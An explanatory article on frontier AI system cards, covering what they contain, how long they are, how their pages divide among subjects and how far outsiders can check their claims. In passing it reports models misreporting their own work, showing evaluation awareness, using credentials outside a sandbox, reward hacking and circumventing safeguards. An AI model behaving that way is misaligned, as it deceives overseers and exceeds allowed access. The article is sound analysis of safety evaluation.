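# System cards for frontier AI models: what they contain and how good their evidence is

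## What is a system card, and what is it meant to show?

A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. The report describes how the developer tested the model, what harm the model might do, and why the developer thinks it can be released anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish such reports, though some call them model cards or model reports.

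OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It begins with a change log, a safety overview, a note on training data and a section on the use of the models inside OpenAI. Next is the "preparedness assessment", in which OpenAI tests whether the models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research itself. OpenAI compares the results with two danger levels, "High" and "Critical", from its standing policy. The card also describes safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model, such as trained refusals, filters that block requests, or restricted access.

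The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's risk ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra High for AI self-improvement, a first for a model it has released outside the company. On the day it started selling the models, OpenAI also reported ways in which they had got worse. Both were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work, and Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, or recognizing that it is being tested. Such disclosure is unusual in any industry, and it is a good part of why people read system cards.

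### History

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document describing what a trained model is for, how well it works for different groups of users, and where it should not be used.

A model is only one part of what people use, though. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare it to an engine, which needs a chassis and wheels to go anywhere. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises along the whole path from data to model to product. Meta's early system cards are very different from the GPT-6.2 one. Meta published 22 of them to explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show in a feed or a search.

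OpenAI used the name differently. Its system cards for the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023 focused on what could go wrong and what OpenAI had done about it. Today's cards developed from those two and are much longer. The card Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Use of the terms "model card" and "system card" has never been fully consistent. In the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded correcting "model card" to "system card" on page 13, but in an entry four days later it referred to "the Opus 4.5 model card".

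The word "system" still matters because the same model can be released with different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained model, but Fable has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity and anyone can use it, while only vetted partners get Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair therefore has to state which of the two the company used for each test, since a Mythos score is evidence about what the model can do and a Fable score is evidence about what the public can get out of it.

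### The card and its neighbours

Developers publish several other documents about safety, and it is easy to look for something in the wrong one.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy that specifies dangerous levels of capability, called thresholds, and the safeguards each level requires. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A framework applies to every model the developer makes and contains no test results.

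A risk report is a periodic document that assesses the overall danger, considering all of a developer's models and safeguards together. Anthropic uses risk reports to cover the overall level of risk, and system cards to cover each new model and whether and how it changes the latest risk assessment. The company publishes a card with each major release but does not always write a new risk report. Its policy requires it to publish an analysis of any new model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

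Referring to a separate risk report saves a lot of repetition, but someone who reads only the system card gets the verdict and recent changes without the full argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer did not intend) at low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". For Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, Anthropic went through the numbered claims of its existing argument and noted which ones the new model had weakened. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likes this format but fears that it lets a company rely on an old argument for too long, because each change looks small by itself. That fear seems reasonable, since with a new model every few weeks, an argument can lose most of its support without any one card recording a large loss.

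Readers need earlier system cards to understand some of OpenAI's releases. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those in two earlier cards. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds to an earlier card to cover a further model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

The launch post is an advertisement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices, reports that the models solved two open problems about black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and covers safety and alignment under one heading. Anthropic's post for the Fable 5 launch, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, summarises the alignment tests in a few sentences and refers readers to the card for the rest. For readers who want something between the post and the card, Anthropic (2026) keeps short summaries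 of its cards on its Transparency Hub.

### From a feared harm to a release decision

Only the card explains why the developer released this particular model. In the abstract of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic promises to "outline the reasoning behind its release". In full, that reasoning has six steps. The developer names a harm it fears, sets a threshold, runs a test, gets a score, interprets the score and decides whether to release the model.

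A hypothetical company fears that its new model could help untrained people break into hospital networks. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives such people "significant help". Before testing, the company defines this as a rise of at least 50 percentage points in their success rate. It recruits 40 volunteers with no background in security and gives each of them a day to get into a replica of a hospital's network. Two of the 20 volunteers with only a search engine succeed, compared with 8 of the 20 who also have the model. This is a rise of 30 points, from 10% to 40%, so the company concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it with its ordinary safeguards.

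The 10% is the baseline, the score the company compares the result against. The 30 points are the uplift, which is how much better people do the task with the model than without it. The conclusion could easily be wrong, even though every step looks sensible.

With only twenty people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 5 to 55 points, so the test cannot rule out that the model is over the line. The result also depends on the baseline. If the comparison group had used last year's model and 7 of them had succeeded, the uplift would be 5 points and the new model would look harmless. That figure would be a fair estimate of what this release adds, but it would understate what AI adds overall.

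Results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The volunteers had an ordinary chat window. With better software and a week of practice, perhaps 14 of the twenty would have got in, an uplift of 60 points. In real cards, details of this kind can be easy to miss. In the change log for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which the model did best on one test from "max effort" to "high effort". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget", tokens being the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Neither correction is alarming, but readers need such details to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation.

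Trials with volunteers are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that other people had already published. The model found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This test compares the model with an earlier one and involves no human participants. The developer still has to infer from such a score what a criminal could do with the model, and defend that inference.

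Test contamination can also distort benchmark scores. If a model saw the test material during training, its score partly reflects memory. Anthropic first stated in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained only on the public training problems of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It then corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test problems. The scores in the corrected chart came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on. A model may also reach the right answer in a way the test's designers did not intend. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found nine more such cases on a web-search benchmark after publication, marked them wrong and lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

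The version of the model that testers had also matters. Developers save copies of a model during training, called snapshots. The Fable 5 results come from the final snapshots unless Anthropic notes otherwise, but the company gave outside testers several versions, some without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one, according to the passage thezvi quotes. Testing a more capable version overstates the danger of the released product, but testing a less capable one would be worse because it would understate the danger.

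Interpreting a score is harder than producing one, because real thresholds are written in words. Anthropic's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, asks whether a model could substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop and use a novel weapon. No test produces a number for that. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear" judgment than for earlier models and added that the model can probably speed up expert teams and raise their chances of success. Five months later it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, although graders estimated that reproducing the test teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. thezvi agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. The invented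 company could answer that question, because it had set its threshold at 50 points beforehand.

A developer can justify releasing a model by arguing either that it is too weak to do a given harm or that the safeguards will hold even if it is strong enough. Anthropic makes the first argument for CB-2 and the second for CB-1, the lower threshold, which concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. It treats Mythos 5 as having the CB-1 capability and relies on filters, access controls and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic says that in such cases it may go into less detail on whether the model crossed the threshold, because less depends on the answer. The second argument needs evidence that the safeguards work, much of which comes from red teaming, in which people attack a model or its filters to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. After red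 teaming by its own staff and by outsiders, Anthropic judged that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters were extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

The company then decides whether to release the model. At Anthropic, in-house experts write up the findings, colleagues comment, and a Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model bears on the latest risk report. Sometimes a company holds a model back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Since a card comes out with a release, the public mostly sees the reasoning behind decisions to release.

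Much of a card lies outside this chain. Scores for coding or finance are there for buyers. The model welfare assessment, in which Anthropic asks whether a model has states or preferences that matter morally, has no release threshold.

### Who reads the cards

Researchers read system cards to learn how the evaluations were set up. They need the prompts, the number of attempts and the baselines to repeat a result or compare two companies. Some researchers also compare the cards themselves. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into a set of trading cards so that people can compare the safety evidence for different models and spot what a developer left out.

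A regulator wants to know whether a company followed its own policy and the law, and so needs the exact wording of the threshold, the evidence on whether the model reached it, and the name of the office that made the decision.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat want buyers to learn from a card which uses are ruled out, how reliable the system is and what its known weaknesses are. They complain that products are hard to compare because every developer structures its cards differently, and they want cards that software can read. Buyers of Fable 5.2 also need to know that a different model answers when the filters block a request. Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests on cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers those on biology.

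Journalists have only an afternoon to read a system card, so they need a figure they can compare with another and some sign of outside review. Help Net Security found both in Anthropic's November release. In more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The article names three outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR. It also reports that the new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes the 3.1% harder to trust.

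## How long are the cards, and which subjects fill them?

Free Systems puts OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words, or roughly two hours of reading. Anthropic's Fable 5 card is 319 pages long and would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page.

The table below gives the length of one card from each of the five developers. The figures for Google, Meta and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In 2025 it reviewed the documents that seven AI developers had published with their leading models and recorded how many pages covered different kinds of test.

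| Developer | Card | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | at least 210 pages |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | at least 71 pages, about 28,000 words |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 17 pages |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 14.5 pages |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 2025 | no card |

The page counts for Anthropic and OpenAI are minimums, based on the page where a late section of each card begins. Meta published its card as a web page, so its count of 14.5 pages is the printed length.

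The last three rows are also old, so the gap between the developers may well have narrowed. Google and Meta have released several models since then, and xAI has begun to publish more. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with any kind of extensive documentation.

Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 model and system cards for their Free Systems trading cards. The documents total about 476,000 words, which would take around 32 hours to read, and average about 21,600 words each. The average given for the "system cards" in the collection is higher, at 30,700 words, presumably because it leaves out the documents that developers call model cards. If so, the model cards must be shorter on average.

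Both averages mostly describe OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models account for 16 of the 28 trading cards now on the Free Systems site. Two others are for Google models and one is for an xAI model. There are fewer system cards than trading cards because each model has its own trading card, but Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a system card.

Anthropic's cards grew quickly through June 2026 and then shrank. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to 122 pages in May 2025. The Opus 4.5 card had 150 pages that November, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) gives 212 pages for the February card. The Opus 4.7 card had 232 pages in April, and the Fable 5 card had 319 in June. By then thezvi, who reads the cards for an audience, was skipping the parts that had changed little.

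Three months later, Anthropic covered Fable 5.1 in about 210 pages, a third fewer than the Fable 5 card, although the new model beat the old one on most of the capability tests. The newer card may be shorter partly because the filters that Anthropic (2026) had to introduce in the earlier card were familiar by September. Those filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building rival AI systems.

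A card's length also depends on when someone measures it, because a card can get longer after reviews have come out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on June 26, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on July 9. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card on September 22 for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to the card's change log.

### How Anthropic divides its pages

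The alignment assessment takes up 49 of the 210 pages in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, or 23%. According to the card's contents list, the alignment assessment starts on page 90 and the welfare assessment follows on page 139.

The next table does the same for three other Anthropic cards. Some of the columns combine sections:

- "Dangerous capabilities" is the section of tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy plus the section on cybersecurity.
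- "Safeguards" is the section on harmful requests and bias plus the one on agents, meaning models that act on their own through software tools.
- "Alignment" includes honesty and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Anthropic gave these subjects their own sections in the Sonnet 4.5 card and later moved them into the alignment assessment.

The Opus 4 row uses the count by the Future of Life Institute, which did not separate out capabilities or welfare.

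| Card | Pages | Capabilities | Dangerous capabilities | Safeguards | Alignment | Welfare | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 122 | no count | 36 (30%) | 10.5 (9%) | about 30 (25%) | no count | 45.5 (37%) |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 147 | 0 | 39 (27%) | 16 (11%) | 74 (50%) | 9 (6%) | 9 (6%) |
| Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 232 | 33 (14%) | 39 (17%) | 37 (16%) | 60 (26%) | 41 (18%) | 22 (9%) |
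| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 210 | 40 (19%) | 45 (21%) | 31 (15%) | 49 (23%) | 27 (13%) | 18 (9%) |

Alignment took up half of the Sonnet 4.5 card. The alignment section had 65 of the 147 pages (44%), and pages on honesty and reward hacking bring the total to 74. A year later, alignment's share was less than half as large.

Most of the drop in alignment pages comes from one kind of analysis, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic lost interest in the subject. The Sonnet 4.5 card has 26 pages of "white-box" work, in which researchers look at what happens inside the network as well as at what the model writes. That subsection is longer than the card's whole 25-page section of tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Fable 5.1 card has about four pages of white-box analyses, a reduction of about 22 pages out of the 25 that alignment lost.

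Alignment's share also fell because Anthropic added other material. The Sonnet 4.5 card had no section on general capabilities, while the Fable 5.1 card has 40 pages on subjects such as coding, mathematics and office work. Without those pages, alignment would make up 29% of the Fable 5.1 card, still far below half.

The number of pages on dangerous capabilities has grown more slowly than the cards as a whole. It went from 36 to 39, stayed there, and then rose to 45, while the cards grew by more than 70%. Dangerous capabilities is the part of the card most closely tied to the release decision, but it gained only 9 pages, compared with about 19 for alignment and 20 for safeguards.

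The number of pages on welfare has changed the most. Welfare got 9 pages in the Sonnet 4.5 card and 41 in the Opus 4.7 card, two more than dangerous capabilities got. In the Fable 5.1 card it got 27, plus about four pages in the appendix that list the welfare interview questions.

These columns are less exact than they look, because some pages could reasonably be counted under more than one subject. The cybersecurity section of the Fable 5.1 card has 14 pages, and about half of them describe how well the filters block attacks. If those seven pages are counted under safeguards, dangerous capabilities and safeguards have 38 pages each, or 18%.

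The numbers for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, are probably close to those for Fable 5.1. thezvi goes through the system card's opening sections in the same order as for Fable 5.1 and finds few surprises in the welfare assessment.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4 the first comprehensive one in the industry. OpenAI has since caught up, at least in page count. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers alignment on pages 20 to 42. Pages 43 to 70 cover monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's written reasoning can tell when the model is misbehaving. Together these sections fill 51 pages, two more than Anthropic gave to alignment in the same month.

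OpenAI spends 13 pages (7 to 19) on problems an ordinary user might run into, including answers to harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), bad health advice and made-up facts. The dangerous-capability tests begin on page 71.

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI moved those tests close to the front of the GPT-6.2 card. Anthropic had already made the same change. Its tests for catastrophic risks came last in the Sonnet 4.5 card, starting on page 123, but by the Opus 4.7 card they came right after the introduction. The order probably matters more than any of the percentages to readers who stop after fifty pages.

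Comparable figures for several companies exist only for 2025. The figures below are the Future of Life Institute's page counts for that year's cards, with shares calculated from those counts. Its term "frontier risk" roughly matches "dangerous capabilities" in the table above.

| Card | Pages | Everyday safety tests | Frontier risk tests | External evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 10.5 (9%) | 36 (30%) | 2 (2%) |
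| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 7 (22%) | 16 (51%) | 5 (16%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 2 (12%) | 8 (47%) | 0.5 (3%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 2 (14%) | 1 (7%) | no count |

OpenAI and Google devoted a larger share of their cards to dangerous capabilities than Anthropic did, but Anthropic published more pages on the subject than the other three combined. Page count seems a fairer measure of how seriously a company took the subject, since a company should not lose credit for dangerous-capability tests because it also wrote thirty pages about alignment.

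The page counts are rough. The institute lists the Opus 4 alignment assessment as pages 22 to 51 in one place and pages 19 to 48 in another. Both ranges are about 30 pages long, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the shares.

The institute also recorded how much detail it found, which is useful for judging Meta's single page. Meta reported that it had evaluated whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks and find security holes, and that it had run expert-designed tests for chemical, biological and similar weapons. It gave no numerical results for either. Meta would get credit for both subjects on a checklist, even though the card doesn't show how the model performed.

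The cards covered deception in different ways and at different lengths. Google spent about two pages on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could get around human oversight, and did not test whether it tended to. OpenAI relied on tests of o3 by an outside group, Apollo Research. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Opus 4's behavior itself and had Apollo run more. In 2026, Campsie and colleagues found similar variation among cards. Some focused on capability benchmarks and others on safety or the decision to release, and the number of numerical tests ranged from a handful to dozens.

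### What page counts miss

Charts and transcripts take up a lot of room. In the Fable 5.1 card, three sections on coding benchmarks all begin on page 168, while a single test of whether the model can design RNA sequences runs for about five pages. That test is relevant to the threshold for novel biological weapons and may deserve the space, but capabilities would make up a much larger share of the card if Anthropic illustrated its coding results as fully. The Opus 4.7 card had seven examples of the model misbehaving, for instance by getting around a safeguard or making something up. Such examples are informative, but they take up much more space than a table of rates would.

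Some of the most important findings are short. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that recent disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The overall assessment takes up about two pages (43 and 44), but it matters more than the 40 pages on capabilities to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

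Many pages are also routine. thezvi observes that much of the GPT-6.2 card has to be there in case something goes wrong, but contains just what a reader would expect. This is a reasonable use of space, because readers need a long run of ordinary results to notice an odd one, and a developer who dropped tests for being predictable could also use that excuse to drop one with embarrassing results. But a card can grow by fifty pages without telling a regular reader much.

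Card lengths leave out evidence published in other documents. A 45-page technical paper on whether models can act by stealth and understand their own situation accompanied Google's 17-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google promised a fuller technical report once the model was no longer a preview. Anthropic published a separate 25-page report on the safeguards for Opus 4. Anthropic wrote about seven times as much as Google if only the cards are counted, but 2.4 times as much (147 pages to 62) if the paper and the safeguards report are included. The low share for dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's 2026 cards has the same limitation, because much of the argument about overall risk is in Anthropic's risk reports.

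A card may cover more than one model. The GPT-5.6 card covers three, so its length is a poor measure of how closely OpenAI examined any one of them.

A better method than counting pages is to first list the subjects developers should cover, then score how well each developer covers them. Researchers have done this for social effects and found that the cards contain little about them.

### Subjects with little or no space

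Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5.1 in about 200 words. It used a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It removed duplicates and filtered the rest, and its web crawler follows the usual rules on which sites allow copying. The model's knowledge ends in June 2026. Anthropic does not name any datasets or give the size of any part of the mix.

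Almost every sentence of this also appears in the Fable 5 card from June, with small changes of wording, and thezvi saw no meaningful difference in the version for Fable 5.2. OpenAI gives data and training no more space, with one page in the GPT-6 Astra card. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the introduction and the training section both begin on page 4, and the safety section begins on page 5.

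Anthropic writes two sentences about the people who rate answers and attack the model. It hires them through outside platforms and says it works only with those that share its belief in fair pay and safe working conditions. It does not say how many people do this work, where they live or what they earn.

The contents list of the Fable 5.1 card has no entry for energy, water, carbon emissions or privacy. It also has none for effects on employment, although Anthropic spends about five pages on how well the model handles professional work, including office and legal tasks.

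Bias gets more space, with seven pages (70 to 76) on political even-handedness, a standard test for social stereotypes, and elections. The stereotype test takes up about three of those pages, compared with four elsewhere for the list of questions for the welfare interviews.

So far, this section has covered a few cards from two companies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, including technical reports, model cards, system cards, blog posts and press releases. It compares them with 183 sources from after a release, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. Of those 183, 152 came entirely from third parties and 13 entirely from developers. In the other 18, a developer reported results for its own models and for competitors' models.

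The researchers scored each source on seven subjects, using a fixed scheme:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- differences in how well a model works for different groups
- environmental cost
- privacy
- financial cost
- the labour of the people who label data and moderate content

They also interviewed developers, both commercial and non-profit, about why they report what they do.

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial. Reporting on environmental impact and bias had declined over time, even though other parts of the cards were expanding during the same years. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did.

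The finding about developers seems solid, but the comparison with third parties needs some care. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each of the seven subjects. An academic paper on bias therefore entered the sample because it was about bias, while a developer's report entered because a model had been released, so the papers naturally cover their subjects in more detail. This doesn't excuse the developers, but the study can't show how often a typical model gets a good outside check.

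The study also covers more than the five big developers, and it predates every 2026 card. It excludes joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute from its numbers, because they mostly deal with subjects like biological weapons. It considers only effects that someone can assess by looking at the model and how it was made. Inequality, public trust and the labour market are outside its scope, so even a perfect score would leave out much of what worries people about AI and society.

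Of the seven subjects, the Fable 5.1 card covers sensitive content well, with long sections on harmful requests, child safety and mental health. It has some material on bias, and its two pages of multilingual benchmarks give some idea of how performance varies by language. It has two sentences on labour and no section on any of the other three subjects.

Reuel and colleagues learned in interviews that companies give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or a regulation requires them. This fits the rest of the card fairly well. Buyers want coding scores, and the card has long sections on severe risks, which Anthropic says it assesses under a compliance framework that covers California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. But it doesn't explain the 27 pages on whether Mythos 5.1 is content with its circumstances, which few customers or regulators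 probably demanded. Anthropic wrote them because people at the company care about the question. A developer that cared as much about electricity or the pay of crowd workers could include those subjects too.

Some gaps matter more than others. If a developer skips a test for stereotypes, an academic with access to the model can run one, and many have. But as Reuel and colleagues point out, only the developer can say authoritatively where the data came from, who moderated it, what the training cost and which infrastructure it used. Outsiders can only guess, for example, how much power it took to train Mythos 5.1.

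## How much of a card can an outsider check?

The evidence for a number in a system card has one of three grades: repeatable, if an outsider can run the test again; confirmed, if an independent group has checked the number; or reported, if readers must rely on the developer's word.

A result is repeatable if people outside the company can run the same test on the same model. They need the test items, the grading rules, the exact model version, the elicitation method and access to the model. If any of the five is missing, they can still run a similar test, but if their score differs from the developer's, they won't know whether the developer made a mistake or the tests were different.

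An external evaluator confirms a result by testing the same claim with adequate access and agreeing with it. The test items can stay secret from everyone else, but the public needs to know who the evaluator was, which version of the model it had, whether the safeguards were on, how long it had to work, and what it concluded.

A result is "reported" if the developer alone vouches for it. Many reported results are probably accurate, but readers can't identify the ones that aren't. Only repeatable and confirmed results count as verifiable safety evidence.

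| | Repeatable | Confirmed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | public | open to the evaluator, or its own | private |
| Grading rules | public | open to the evaluator | often just a summary |
| Model version | named and still available | named, with safeguards on or off | sometimes named |
| Elicitation | public in full | open to the evaluator, or its own choice | often just a summary |
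| Access to the model | anyone | the evaluator, for long enough | the developer |

Few results in the cards come close to the first column. GPT-6 Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, a public test of how well models answer clinicians' questions, is one that does. Long answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI adjusts for length and publishes the formula. An answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowers its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. Without the formula, an outsider who got 68.2 might have accused OpenAI of a mistake. OpenAI did revise Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22, because it had set up the original evaluations wrongly.

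Outsiders can't repeat a public test if the developer changes the grading in private. SEC-bench Pro is a public set of 183 flaws in the software that runs web pages. OpenAI decided that the public grader could not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it had another AI agent audit each attempt. The audit probably made the score more accurate, but outsiders who use the public grader will get a different number until the test's maintainers adopt the change.

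### Are the most important claims the hardest to check?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. They call this an "evidential inversion" because researchers in most of machine learning expect more openness about a result when more depends on it. The four Oxford computer scientists want reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to demand better evidence.

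They divide safety claims into five types, each with an invented example:

- **Harmlessness:** the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. To check this, an outsider needs the prompts, the grading procedure and the model version. Developers typically hold back the prompts and the instructions to the people who rate the answers.
- **Alignment:** a training method cut toxic answers by 80%. An outsider needs the details of the training and a copy of the model from before it, and developers almost never release these.
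- **Red teaming:** outside attackers found no dangerous level of help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An outsider needs the attackers' protocol, the threshold and the reason for choosing that threshold.
- **Controllability:** the model refuses 99% of variations on a jailbreak. An outsider needs the jailbreaks, the written rules the model learned from, and the scoring guide.
- **Overall risk:** the model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure. An outsider needs to know what the developer tested, how, and who judged the results. Descriptions of the method are usually vague, and only the developer's own staff had access.

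Vishwarupe and colleagues then rate how reproducible different claims are. They rate ordinary image-recognition results "high", scores on general knowledge tests "moderate", safety scores "low", red-team summaries "minimal", and a card's conclusion about overall risk "near zero". The claims become more important as their reproducibility falls.

This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the ranking suggests. The paper's ratings are judgments, not scores from a sample of claims, and they draw on studies of transparency in general, including an index that gave AI developers an average of 40 points out of 100. The 94% example also fits badly, because it refers to HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. A developer that reports a HarmBench score has not withheld the prompts, though it may have withheld the grading details.

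A conclusion about overall risk also differs from a score because it is a judgment about what the tests show together. If Anthropic published every test behind its view that the risk from misalignment is low, outsiders could rerun the tests but not the judgment. Some of the drop from "high" to "near zero" would therefore remain even with full disclosure. Readers could at least trace the judgment back to its evidence, and it is reasonable to complain that they usually can't.

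The paper's best real example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose it because they consider its disclosure the most cooperative that anyone can currently observe. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations. But Anthropic redacted important sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not repeat the safety results.

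### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is of some use to someone who wants to build one. OpenAI wrote three biological attack scenarios to test its safeguards and showed them only to selected outsiders. In another test, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser without human guidance. Astra had a working attack on a test build after 29 hours and on the official release 12 hours later. OpenAI did not name the browser because its makers might not have fixed the flaws yet.

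Keeping a test private can also make it better. ExploitBench is a public test built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of known flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from the following year, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a private version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. The private version is better evidence of what Astra can do, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

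Privacy also limits which tests a developer can publish. OpenAI builds some tests from real ChatGPT conversations, including ones where users reported a factual error, and it can't simply post those conversations online.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some material must stay secret and propose three tiers of disclosure. In the public tier, which is the default, authors release everything needed to rerun a test, and the result counts fully as evidence. In the controlled tier, authors show dangerous material to a confidential panel of five to seven people from universities and government safety institutes. The panel publishes a statement on whether the evidence is adequate, and the claim gets strong but qualified support. The restricted tier is for material that even a confidential panel can't see. Authors can mention results based on this material as background, but can't use them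 to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

The paper would also require a scope statement for every claim, saying which version of the model the developer tested, in what environment, with which safeguards and tools, and how much uncertainty remains. This would take developers very little work. Anthropic already notes throughout its cards whether it tested the Fable or the Mythos version.

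The proposal has an obvious gap as a way to fix system cards, because companies don't submit them to NeurIPS. The authors reply that companies value the prestige of peer review. That may be true for research papers, but a company publishes a card on launch day and won't wait months for reviewers. Capacity is also a problem, since the confidential panel would start with at most five papers per conference, while a single card can contain dozens of safety claims.

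The rule for the restricted tier is still a good one for readers to apply themselves. A company may be right to hide its bioweapon tests from everyone, but then it shouldn't expect people to fully accept its claim that a model is "below the threshold", because otherwise companies would find it easiest to be vague about the most dangerous subjects.

The danger of publishing test items doesn't justify leaving out the number of items, the margin of error or the threshold. In one test, OpenAI measured whether Astra could find 41 real bugs from the company's own research. Astra scored 78.05%. OpenAI describes this as below its indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement, but doesn't give the threshold where it discusses the result. Nobody could misuse the threshold, and without it readers can't tell whether Astra fell short by one bug or by eight.

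### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 card

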